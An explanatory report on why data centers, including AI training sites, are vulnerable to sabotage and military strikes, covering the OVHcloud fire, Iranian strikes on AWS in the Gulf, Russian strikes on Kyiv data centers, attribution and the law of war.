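# Data centers as targets of sabotage and attack, and the risk to AI facilities in Europe

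## What a data center depends on and why anyone would attack one

A data center is a building or campus that houses servers and the power, cooling and network links they need. Banks, hospitals, ministries and shops run their software and keep their records in data centers, and many rent capacity from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Some of the newest and largest data centers hold an AI training cluster, which links thousands of specialized chips so that they work as one machine to train an AI model.

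The people who guard data centers have mostly prepared for intruders, but in 2026 attacks came from the air. Iranian drones struck Amazon's facilities in the Gulf in March. In October, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex, reportedly in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. Most of Europe is at peace, but several European governments accuse Russia of sabotage on their soil, and the continent is building its own AI facilities. The danger to those facilities depends on what a data center needs to run and what an attacker would gain by cutting that off.

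### Electricity

Data centers get power from the grid through high-voltage lines that run to a substation, where a transformer lowers the voltage for local use. Big data centers often have their own substations. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, describes the transformer as a large, specialist piece of equipment, generally a tank with an iron core, copper windings and insulating oil.

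Inside the site, the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS. One part converts the grid's alternating current into direct current and keeps a bank of batteries charged; another converts direct current back into the steady alternating current that the servers need. BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), a report by the French state's industrial accident investigators, describes this arrangement. If the grid fails, the batteries take over without a gap while diesel generators start. Batteries do not last long. At the French site in the report, they ran for an estimated 20 minutes once both the grid and the generators were off. Generators run as long as they have fuel, and operators commonly store enough for a day or more and arrange deliveries after that.

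So losing grid power alone should not cause an interruption that customers would notice, at least for the first day. For example, late on 20 March 2025 a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London, which supplied part of Heathrow Airport, and within half an hour the whole substation was out of service. NESO counted 71,655 homes and businesses that lost power, and the airport closed for most of the next day. Three large data centers, run by Ark, Virtus and CyrusOne, lost the same supply but kept running on their own generators. One new data center stood less than half a mile from the substation, and according to The Star's *A fire plunged Heathrow airport into darkness* (2025), nobody who relied on it would have noticed the power cut.

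The evidence that the three sites stayed up comes largely from what the companies told the investigators, but the local network company's actions fit their account. The network company asked the data centers to stay off the grid, or to draw no more than one megawatt, until it had a transformer back in service. The data centers kept burning diesel until they were satisfied that the grid could carry their full load. A local blackout is therefore expensive and worrying for an ordinary data center with working generators, but a neighboring airport may fare much worse.

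Some AI facilities are deliberately built without this protection. *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft's engineering account of its newest AI data centers, says that very reliable grid power lets the company do without on-site generators, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for its GPUs, the chips that do the training. This saves money and construction time, and it is a sensible trade-off for ordinary grid faults, which are rare and mostly short. But an outage like the one at North Hyde would immediately stop chips powered this way, and they would stay off until the grid came back, so the London data centers' reassuring record does not apply to these facilities.

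### Heat and data

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Fans, pumps and chillers remove it from the server halls, controlled by a building-control system, the computers that run a building's power, cooling and alarms. If the cooling stops while the power stays on, the halls heat up, and the servers slow down and then switch themselves off. This takes minutes in a hall packed with AI chips, but may take longer in a half-empty hall with older machines. The servers usually survive and resume work when the cooling returns. Damage to power-distribution equipment can also disable a facility whose servers are intact, as Mint points out. An intruder in the control computers might be able to disable a facility without physically damaging it, a danger that a former White House cyber official raises in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security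 Threats* (2026).

Data enters and leaves a data center through optical fiber. Large sites buy several routes from different carriers, so if a digger cuts one cable, they lose only some capacity. If every route fails, outside users immediately lose access to the site, but the machines keep running and the data on them is safe. A training run that has its data on site can continue, though nobody can monitor it remotely.

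A fire in the server halls can destroy data that exists nowhere else. Shortly after half past midnight on 10 March 2021, fire broke out almost simultaneously in two ground-floor rooms of a Strasbourg data center owned by the French cloud provider OVHcloud. One room held backup batteries and the other UPS equipment. By morning the fire had destroyed the whole building and four of the twelve rooms in the building next to it. Nobody was hurt. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were offline, according to public figures that BEA-RI cites.

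The fire spread because the designers had opened the building to outside air to save on cooling, because it had no automatic extinguishing system, and because the backup power delayed the firefighters. Generators on such a site start automatically when the grid goes off, and batteries stay live after that, so firefighters could not safely use water on a large scale until about 2:30, nearly two hours after the first alarm. By then the whole building was on fire. In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) pointed out that no rule had required automatic extinguishers. It also said that it was fitting them at every site that lacked them, raising the fire resistance of its compartments from one hour to two, and moving batteries into separate buildings where it could.

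The fire also interrupted services in two other buildings on the campus that did not burn, because staff had to isolate the electricity, inspect and clean the equipment and restart it in stages, as BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation* explains. The following week, OVHcloud was only beginning to restore power to the surviving buildings, and some customers were still waiting to hear whether their data could be saved, according to DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud begins process of restarting three of its Strasbourg data centers*.

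Two companies that had paid extra for backups learned that OVHcloud had kept the copies in the same data center as the originals. DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud ordered to pay 250k to two customers who lost data* reports that a commercial court awarded them €100,000 and €150,000, and that OVHcloud appealed. Many other customers had no backup. OVHcloud's founder, Octave Klaba, said in ITPro's *OVH data centre fire shows backups should be standard, founder says* that customers had often wrongly assumed backups came with the contract.

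Losing data is a different harm from losing service. A service can restart elsewhere within hours if a copy of its data exists at a safe distance. Without such a copy, repairs cannot recover lost data, as happened again in 2026 to some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf.

### Cloud regions and training clusters

Cloud providers design their services to keep running when a building fails. A cloud region is a geographic area in which a provider runs several data centers as one service. The provider divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. The zones are physically separate and have their own power and cooling, so that one fault does not stop them all. If a customer runs the same program in two zones and one fails, traffic moves to the other with little disruption.

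This requires the customer to have paid for the second copy and the surviving zone to have spare capacity, and somebody should have tested the switch beforehand. Bloomberg Government reports that companies get few real chances to rehearse it. The design also relies on faults happening one at a time, but a coordinated attack can cause a correlated failure, in which several backups fail from one cause. The Iranian strikes, which hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, are the obvious example. Protection against such an attack requires a copy in a distant region, but the law sometimes forbids moving the data out of the country.

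An AI training cluster is harder to spread out. In each step of training, every chip works through its share of the data, the chips combine their results, and the program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) before the next step begins. The chips exchange results so often that slow connections leave them idle, which is why Microsoft stacks its racks on two floors to keep the cables between chips short. Because each step needs results from every chip, one failed chip can halt the whole job.

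Among thousands of chips, some fail all the time, even without an attack. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and the state of the training run at one moment. After a failure, the job restarts from the latest checkpoint, so a power cut erases the work done since that save and delays training by the time the restart takes. If a team saves often and keeps its checkpoints somewhere safe, a short outage sets it back by hours. Bloomberg Government's statement that even the slightest disruption to an AI data center can have long-term consequences for training therefore seems too strong.

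Losing the chips is far more damaging. The half-trained model survives in its checkpoints, but training needs another cluster of about the same size to continue, and few are idle. Spreading processing over many small facilities near users helps with some tasks but cannot replace the large clusters that train advanced systems, according to Mint. Once a model is finished, answering users' questions with it is more like ordinary cloud work, and the operator can move that work to any site with suitable chips available.

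It may be becoming less necessary to keep the chips in one place. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, describes a job that runs across "a network of sites" joined by dedicated fiber over thousands of miles. If such a network can keep running without one of its sites, losing a building would slow a training run but not end it. The run would also depend on the long fiber links, however. For now this is one very rich company's design, and most clusters are still on a single campus.

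### Why a data center makes an inviting target

A data center is tied to its grid connection, cooling and fiber, so its operator cannot move it overnight as an army can move a radar or a missile launcher. Relocating would mean building another one. A data center is also too big to hide. Mint gives around 100,000 square feet (about 9,300 square meters) for a conventional one and says that sites for advanced AI can be substantially larger. Size does offer some protection, since damage to one hall can leave the others usable. On the Strasbourg campus, a fire that burned for hours destroyed one building completely but only part of another.

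How long an attack disrupts a data center depends mostly on whether spare parts are available. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a buyer without a spare can wait a year or more for one. Advanced chips are scarce even for customers who can buy them freely, and are harder still to replace for a country under export controls, such as Russia. Losing the grid connection for a night is a minor problem, but a site that loses its transformers or chips may be out of use for many months, even if repair crews arrive the same day.

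What an attacker wants from all this varies a good deal, and so does what would satisfy him.

| Motive | What the attacker would count as success |
|---|---|
| Weakening an enemy's forces | Military units lose computing, data or communications while they need them |
| Hurting an enemy's economy | Payments, deliveries and offices stop, and repairs cost a great deal |
| Retaliation | The other side suffers a loss like the one it inflicted, and everybody sees it |
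| Coercion short of war | A government changes its policy or hesitates, and does not hit back |
| Slowing a rival's AI | The rival loses chips that it cannot soon replace |
| Political protest | The cause gets attention, or a project is delayed or abandoned |
| Personal grievance | The person or company that the attacker blames comes to harm |

The same attack can fail by one of these measures and succeed by another. If someone had set the North Hyde fire to knock out the nearby data centers, the attack would have failed, but it would have worked very well as a way to frighten the public and shut an airport. Generators and availability zones protect the service against an enemy general or a rival AI developer who wants to disrupt it, but they do much less against an attacker who wants headlines. Some attackers do not need to go near the servers. Bloomberg Government mentions the shooting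 at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center project.

Observers also can't infer the motive from the damage. The Yandex sites that Ukraine struck housed three supercomputers with American-designed AI chips, so an observer could take the strikes for an attempt to hold back Russian AI. The reports that Mint draws on describe the strikes as retaliation, and both explanations may be true.

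### Strike, sabotage, crime or accident

A strike is an open military attack by drone or missile. Sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption outside open combat, by or for a state or a group. Both can destroy a data center, but a strike usually comes from a known enemy and leaves weapon debris, and the attacker often claims it publicly. A state that uses sabotage generally hopes to deny it. The two also require different defenses, because a fence does not stop a missile and air defense does little against arson.

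Sabotage is a crime almost everywhere, but most crime at data centers has no state or organized group behind it. A thief may want copper, for example, or a dismissed employee may want revenge. Transformers and batteries also catch fire by accident, so accidents are the baseline for judging a suspicious event. An investigator who finds a burned substation near a data center has to rule out neglect before blaming a foreign power.

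Attribution means establishing, with evidence, that a particular state or group was responsible. For suspected sabotage this takes several steps, and the evidence can run out at any of them. Investigators have to show, with the help of fire experts and engineers, that the damage was deliberate. They have to identify the person who did it from cameras, phones or traces at the scene. Then they have to connect that person to whoever gave the order, and many cases stall at this step. Intelligence services often work through a proxy, a person recruited to carry out an act for them, often for money and without knowing who the client is. A court can convict the proxy on solid evidence and still learn little about who paid. Governments do name foreign states, but they often rely on intelligence that they will not publish. Outsiders can then judge only how specific the accusation is and whether other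 governments with their own sources agree. In international law, a private person's act counts as a state's own if that person acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, which is hard to prove when the person was recruited by a stranger on a messaging app.

Finding the cause of a fire can take months. National Grid's *North Hyde Substation Incident* (2025) records that the substation's owner was still working with the police to understand the cause two days after the North Hyde fire. Sabotage was a reasonable suspicion at that point. More than three months after the fire, NESO reported that moisture had most likely entered part of the transformer and caused a short circuit, and that nobody had acted on a warning from an oil sample taken in July 2018. In Strasbourg, investigators had camera footage, sensor records and help from the operator's staff, but after fourteen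 months they still could not say why the fire had started.

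## Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with drone and missile attacks on Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. AWS at first reported only a "localized power issue" in one availability zone, according to the notices collected in Pingoru's *Alkira incident* (2026). The next morning, local time, a drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Late on 2 March, US time, AWS publicly blamed drone strikes for the damage in both countries, as Fortune (2026) reported.

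DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* describes the attack as probably the first publicly confirmed combat hit on a very large data center run by an American company. The digital-rights group SMEX calls it the first deliberate attack on private commercial data centers in any war. That is doubtful, because Russian strikes had been hitting Ukrainian data centers since 2022.

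### From March to September

Bahrain's cloud region failed in stages. On 23 March Alkira, a networking company that relies on AWS, noticed problems in a second Bahraini zone (*Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region*, 2026). On 31 March Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which claimed the strikes, threatened to target American technology companies in the Middle East, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple. An Amazon facility in Bahrain was attacked on 1 April, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. AWS says that disruption to a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. The 1 April strike is the most likely cause, but Amazon has declined to comment on individual strikes, and the zone may already have been impaired.

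In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but they were fighting again by July. On 21 July the Guards said that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026) noted in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody could independently verify this at the time. Customers had little to notice because the AWS region was already down, and BTW Media found no new impact on AWS's status page. On 24 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed another Amazon data center in Bahrain.

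Later evidence supports part of these claims. Bloomberg obtained images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites that show damage at two sites, in the same places as in Iran's sharper pictures. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon* reports that the analyst Adam Farrar confirmed the damage for Bloomberg but could not determine its extent. ACLED, which monitors conflicts, dates the hits to 18 and 21 July at one site and 22 and 24 July at the other. The first site belongs to Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms company, which hosts AWS equipment there. Iran very probably did strike both sites, but the evidence does not confirm its claim that it destroyed them. Better pictures may be slow to appear, because Washington has asked two American satellite companies to limit what they release from the region.

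On 15 September AWS announced that data stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of the three zones of its UAE region, was permanently lost. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* quotes the company's promise of a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. In the UAE, AWS is replacing equipment and still trying to recover data in the other two zones.

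### Impact, power and water

AWS's notice after the first strikes, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), mentions structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting. Only the structural damage came directly from the weapons. At one UAE site, the impact threw sparks and started a fire, and emergency crews then switched off the power supply and the generators, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. The crews had good reason to cut the backup power, since live backup power had delayed firefighters in Strasbourg for nearly two hours. Generators kept London's data centers running through the North Hyde fire, but they are of little use when the fire is inside the data center and crews shut them off.

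In Bahrain, a whole zone lost power although the first drone did not hit the building. AWS said it had to repair the building, cooling and power systems, coordinate with the authorities and make sure its staff could work safely. Its estimate of the recovery time grew from "many hours" on the morning of 2 March to at least a day that afternoon, and was several months on 30 April. Each estimate would have given customers who were waiting for the repair a reason to wait a little longer.

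AWS has not said what finally destroyed the data. Fire and water are obvious possible causes in the UAE, and in Bahrain the later strikes may have hit machines that had survived the March strikes. AWS engineers were also trying to recover equipment in a country still under attack.

### Who lost service and who lost data

The strikes disrupted banking platforms, payment systems, taxi apps and delivery services in the UAE, according to Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus*. Companies also lost internal software that ran on AWS. A Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, says some banking operations were affected, citing one person familiar with the matter. Nobody has published a count of the banks or customers affected.

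These apps ran on AWS's basic services, which include rented servers, file storage and databases. The web console customers use to manage these services was also faulty, which made it harder to move out, so AWS prioritized the tools customers needed to copy their data to other regions. More than six months later, over 130 services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and AWS had restored only five in each place, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

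A customer's losses depended mostly on where it kept copies of its data. Snowflake, which stores and analyzes business data, told customers with a replica elsewhere to switch to it. Its notice *AWS* (2026) warned that customers without one might be unable to sign in or use their data at all. According to *Complete outage in prod-me-central-1* (2026) by Grafana, whose software monitors other companies' systems, Grafana lost its entire UAE service and asked customers to set up a new account in another region if they could not wait for the service to return. This restored their monitoring, but without any records stuck in the old account.

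Kong, which sells software for managing traffic between programs, began moving its UAE service to Bahrain but found that critical AWS services there were not responding either, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). By that evening, it had a read-only version running that let customers download their settings but not change them.

After the first zone in Bahrain failed in March, AWS began recommending that customers leave the region. They had roughly a month before the region went down in April, and most left in time. After the outage, customers of the database company MongoDB could no longer run, change or move their Bahrain databases, or restore them from backups. On 3 September, twelve days before Amazon's announcement, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) already said that data held only in Bahrain could not be recovered. MongoDB's UAE customers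 could still move their databases, and the company urged them to do so at once.

AWS says most customers in both countries restored operations elsewhere, from backups or from data that was still readable. It has not said how many did not, or how much data they lost.

Some UAE companies may have had no copy of their data abroad because of the country's strict rules on keeping data at home. The government has since let some of them move data abroad while AWS rebuilds, according to the Wall Street Journal report. This exception was sensible, but because it came after the strikes, it could help only companies whose data was still readable or who had a copy elsewhere in the country.

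### Why the spare zones did not help

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the March strikes broke the standard recovery plans by impairing two of the three availability zones in AWS's UAE region. The third zone kept working at first, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two. Many systems that store several copies of the same data accept a change only when a majority of the copies confirm it, so one copy out of three is not enough. AWS had to rewrite parts of its storage software to run on what was left.

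Suppose, for illustration, that each of three zones fails in 1% of years and that they fail independently, as the design assumes. There are three possible pairs of zones, so the chance that exactly two fail in the same year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99. The chance that all three fail is 0.01³. The chance that at least two fail is therefore about 0.03%, or once in more than 3,000 years. Even this overstates the danger, because two zones that fail in the same year are not down at the same time if engineers repair the first before the second fails.

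Now suppose that ordinary faults never happen, but an attack comes in 1% of years and disables each zone with a probability of 70%. In a year with an attack, the chance of losing two or more zones is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or about 78%. The overall chance is therefore about 0.8% a year.

| In any one year, the chance that | Independent faults | Coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|
| a particular zone fails | 1% | 0.7% |
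| two or more zones fail | 0.03% | 0.8% |
| all three zones fail | 0.0001% | 0.3% |

Each zone is slightly safer in the second case, but losing two or more is about 26 times as likely. The figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of how often such attacks will happen. But the comparison shows why a provider's excellent record with ordinary faults is almost no help in predicting how well it will keep running in a war.

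A copy in a distant region would greatly reduce the risk. If that copy also fails in 1% of years, and for unrelated reasons, a customer would lose both the copy and most of the home region in about 0.008% of years. This holds only if the same enemy cannot reach both regions, a condition that Kong's move to Bahrain did not meet.

The UAE's zones failed together, but Bahrain's second zone went down weeks after its first. In peacetime, AWS might well have repaired the first by then. In a war, repairs take longer and the attacker can strike again before they are finished. AWS said on 15 September that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ stands for availability zone). That seems a fair account of the design, but customers who had paid for two zones may not have been protected.

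### Did the data centers serve American forces?

Iran has given several reasons for its strikes. In March, state television said that the Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March strikes, notes that it is unclear how blowing up a building would achieve this. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reports that on 21 July the Guards presented their attack as a response to American air strikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Three days later, according to Boursorama's *Guerre high-tech*, they said that the data center they had just hit played a major role in collecting information for the US army.

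Amazon works for the American military. It shares a $9 billion cloud contract with Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and it has long-term contracts with the Israeli military, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI. US forces also reportedly kept using Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs largely on Amazon's cloud, during the campaign against Iran.

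Just Security found no public evidence that any of the armed forces in the war had used the data centers that Iran hit. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep the US military's data inside the United States or on the military's own premises, and moving it to a commercial site in the Gulf would need special permission. These rules make it unlikely that the US military stored data at the sites, but they matter less for processing. Distance adds delay, so a military that wants quick answers from an AI system has a reason to run it close to the fighting. The armed forces of the UAE or Bahrain could also have been customers, and Iran was at war with both countries once it had bombed them.

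Iran's claim is therefore possible but unproven. Iran's first explanation, that it attacked to identify the facilities' role, counts against the claim because it implies that Iran did not already know that role. RUSI's account of the motive is easier to believe: the strikes hurt America's Gulf allies, used up their scarce air defenses and raised the economic cost of the war. The strikes would have had these effects even if no American forces relied on the servers.

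### The law on attacking a data center

Article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on civilian objects, which it defines as anything that is not a military objective. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but the same definition applies to them as customary law, meaning rules that states have come to accept as binding through long practice. It applies equally to all sides, whoever started the war, so it also covers the US and Israeli strikes that reportedly hit at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them said to have links to the Guards.

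A data center's importance to civilians does not affect whether it is a lawful target. The legal definition does not consider whether infrastructure is "critical" or "essential", as Just Security explained in July in a broader article on infrastructure. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target either. The particular building must serve the military or be almost certain to do so later. Storing intelligence, helping to plan operations or running military AI would count. Having trained a military model in the past would not, unless the site still had a current or planned military use. An AI training cluster could therefore be a lawful target while it trains a model for an army and a protected civilian object a year later.

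Lawyers disagree about how closely an object must be linked to the fighting to be a lawful target. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war says that an object's contribution need not be direct or proximate, but a study group of the International Law Association would require a proximate connection. The American reading makes it easier to justify an attack on a commercial cloud, including one run by an American company.

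Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure what a building is for must treat it as civilian, so attacking it to find out breaks the rule. Just Security concludes that the March strikes were unlawful if the sites were not in military use and were not almost certain to be used that way later, but leaves open whether that was so. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. That may prove right, but it depends on facts about the sites' customers that only Amazon and the governments have. Iran's reference to Darkhovin does not help its case, because a wish for revenge does not make a civilian building a military objective. Article 52 also expressly forbids reprisals against civilian objects, though states dispute whether that ban binds those outside the Protocol.

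The law is harder to apply to a data center that serves both military and civilian users. If military use makes the data center a military objective, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes one, no matter how many of its servers hold civilian data such as bank records. To attack it lawfully, the attacker must still take feasible precautions to spare civilians and must follow the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

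Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts of such a building counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel hold that it does not, at least if the attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. On this view, an army could destroy a thousand companies' servers to reach one military customer's, and would have to weigh only the harm to people and other property. The International Committee of the Red Cross, with wide support, holds that damage to the civilian servers does count. The attacker would then also have to consider less destructive means, such as a cyber operation against the military user's servers alone.

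Even the stricter view may leave out much of the harm in the Gulf, because the rule covers death, injury and damage to objects. A week-long payment outage does not obviously count unless someone is physically harmed as a result. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". If it isn't, the permanent loss of civilian records that AWS announced in September might not count either, even though many customers' records were worth far more than the machines.

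Backups also affect the calculation. Destroying one of several copies of an army's data brings only a small military advantage, which justifies less civilian harm. Destroying scarce AI chips that an army is using could bring a much larger advantage.

Microsoft data centers in the Netherlands reportedly held intelligence for an Israeli military unit, including intercepted Palestinian phone calls, until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that strikes on data centers can widen a conflict beyond its original borders. This could happen, for example, if a data center in a neutral country hosts military work. Its other customers would probably not know that they shared the building with an army.

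### The redesign of the UAE's AI campus

Before the war, the UAE planned to build one of the largest AI sites in the world. The Stargate campus, announced in May 2025 with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco as partners, was to cover ten square miles (26 square kilometers) and draw 5 gigawatts of power. The Wall Street Journal estimates that such sites cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, mostly for chips. At that rate, the whole campus would put at least $250 billion of investment in one place within 200 miles of Iran.

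The UAE is considering spreading data centers across the country, putting some underground, using blast-resistant concrete and installing drone and missile interceptors, according to a Reuters report summarized in BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. The Reuters report relies on unnamed sources, and the government has not announced a decision.

Dispersal is the most promising of these ideas because it is the only one that limits the loss when an attack succeeds. It suits answering users' questions, but training relies on short links between chips, so dispersed sites would need very fast fiber between them, as in Microsoft's design. The UAE is also too small to put any site beyond Iran's range.

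Strong walls and underground halls would protect chips from fragments and from near misses like the first one in Bahrain. But they would add a great deal to the cost, and the chips would still need power and cooling from outside. Interceptors can reduce the number of drones and missiles that get through, but Iran has launched more than 2,800 at the UAE during the war, and the first two hits on Amazon's sites were enough to cripple a cloud region. An air defense that would be excellent for a city might therefore be inadequate for a data center.

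Investors are divided. OpenAI, which had agreed to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease in September. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, told the Wall Street Journal that hitting a couple of data centers frightens away the rest, as it does with shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. But Microsoft is still building a 200-megawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, and it and Amazon both said in August that they would open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

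## Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, 2022 to 2026

The Russian-language broadcaster RTVI (2026) reports that a Russian missile destroyed a backup government data center in Kyiv in February 2022, four years before Iranian drones reached Amazon's buildings in the Gulf. Russia began its full-scale invasion that same month. Ukraine had removed the legal barriers to moving its records to safety only a week before the invasion.

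### Moving state data abroad

Until February 2022, Ukrainian rules had largely kept state records on government servers inside the country. On 17 February parliament passed a law that let public bodies use commercial clouds. In March the government allowed ministries to keep systems and data abroad while martial law lasted. Amazon and Microsoft provided cloud capacity, and Amazon sent rugged storage devices that officials filled with copies of state registers. Amazon later said it had helped move more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data for ministries, universities and banks.

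Ukraine has not published a full list of the host countries, but Poland reportedly took some of the early copies. The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, an Associated Press report from October 2026, mentions only "allied European countries" and says the copies there have helped limit the damage from Russian attacks. The UAE, by contrast, relaxed its rules on keeping data at home only after Iran hit Amazon's data centers.

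Storing copies abroad protects records, but the equipment that connects Kyiv's homes and offices to the internet has to be in or near Kyiv. Many of the servers of local broadcasters and web hosting companies also have to be there. According to RTVI, Ukraine has about 43 commercial data centers, around 27 of them in the capital. Russia began attacking these data centers systematically in September 2026.

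### The strikes from September to December 2026

The campaign began on 11 September with a strike on BeMobile, one of the largest commercial data centers in Kyiv. From then on, Russia's defense ministry named its targets in regular statements, which the Russian technology site CNews collected in *Россия нанесла удар по одному из крупнейших украинских ЦОД* (2026) and *Россия громит украинские ЦОДы и Vodafone. Власти призывают готовиться к худшему* (2026). The operators confirmed many of these hits, but not all.

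| Date | Site or operator | What Russia's defense ministry claimed | What operators or Ukrainian sources reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 20 and 29 September | BeMobile | It carries intelligence data for the army | After the first strike, cloud companies that rented space there had temporary faults and moved most services to backup sites |
| 17 September | De Novo | It processes and stores intelligence data | The company did not confirm the strike; an indirect hit had damaged the site in July |
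| 23 September | New Telco and United DC | They serve the defense ministry and the security agencies | No confirmation for either site, but several internet providers reported damaged equipment that day |
| 23 and 29 September | Parkovy | It processes data partly for the army | The operator closed the site by 1 October |
| 25 and 26 September | Cosmonova | Data centers handle the army's intelligence data (a general statement) | The second hit shut the site down |
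| 25 September and 19 October | Datagroup | The same general statement | The first strike damaged a site and the second destroyed one; services continued from backup sites |
| 27 September | Vodafone Ukraine, Kyivstar and Omega Telecom | They provide the army with communications or data storage | Omega Telecom closed its Kyiv data center in early October |
| 28 September | Ukrtelecom and Dreamline | They provide the army with internet service | Fire in a National Academy of Sciences building near a Ukrtelecom office |

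The closure announcements are the best evidence in the table, because a company has little reason to claim falsely that it has lost its building. The ministry's claims about how the army used the sites are much weaker evidence, and no independent source has verified them.

The list is incomplete. On 24 September a strike destroyed the data center that housed the Ukrainian servers of the hosting company MiroHost. InternetUA's *Хмарні мішені* (2026) counts about ten Kyiv data centers that Russia damaged or destroyed in September. In early October the ministry said it had also hit a data center of the commercial bank UkrSibbank. An attack on 20 October damaged the Kyiv data center GigaCenter, according to a GigaCenter statement cited by the Russian state outlet Ukraina.ru in *Новая волна цифрового блэкаута* (2026).

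The most recent claims are the hardest to check. In late November, the ministry said drones had hit the server rooms of the company MKM Telecom but did not say where, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*. It said that overnight into 2 December, drones hit a data center in Dnipro that helped the Ukrainian army process intelligence and satellite images. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reported that the extent of the damage was unknown.

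Most of these sites are very different from Amazon's in the Gulf. Many are a few rooms of servers inside an office building, and Parkovy was in a convention center. Employees often escaped unhurt because they had evacuated in time, but neighbors were sometimes hurt. The fire at the Academy of Sciences killed one person and injured three, according to Kyiv's mayor.

### Homes, television and banks

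The first strikes caused little trouble for the public, but on 23 September around 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems, according to Ukraine's digital ministry. The monitoring group NetBlocks recorded partial losses of connectivity at four or more providers (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). One of them, Utels, restored service to most of its customers within about two hours. Another, Pavutyna, temporarily lost nearly half its network.

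Three days later the television channel Novyny.Live and the military broadcaster Armiia TV suspended their programs. The video players on the website of Suspilne, the public broadcaster, stopped working because Cosmonova ran them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. Viewers also had trouble receiving some of the country's biggest commercial channels.

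There is less evidence about banks. Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents the internet exchange point 1-IX, said the attack on Parkovy had disrupted a large bank. RTVI inferred that he probably meant PrivatBank, because its customers were complaining on social media at the time. RTVI also mentioned faults in the state procurement system, and users reported problems with Diia, the government's app for official documents and services.

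Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia was trying to cut off the connections that carry air-raid warnings, which many Ukrainians receive on their phones. There are no public reports of a warning failing to arrive because of a damaged data center, but the risk is serious because the outages came while missiles and drones were still falling on the city.

### Why one building can take down many providers

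A small internet provider needs only a few racks for its core equipment, which carries all its customers' traffic, and it usually rents this space in someone else's data center. The best place is a building where many other networks already have equipment, because connecting to them takes only a short cable. Such a building often holds an internet exchange point, where many networks pass traffic to one another. Sharing a building saves networks money and makes their connections faster, so they tend to gather in a few locations.

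However, companies that look independent to their customers can fail together. A business may pay two providers so that one can cover for the other, without knowing that both keep their core equipment on the same floor. A single hit can then cause the kind of correlated failure that in the UAE took a coordinated attack on several sites.

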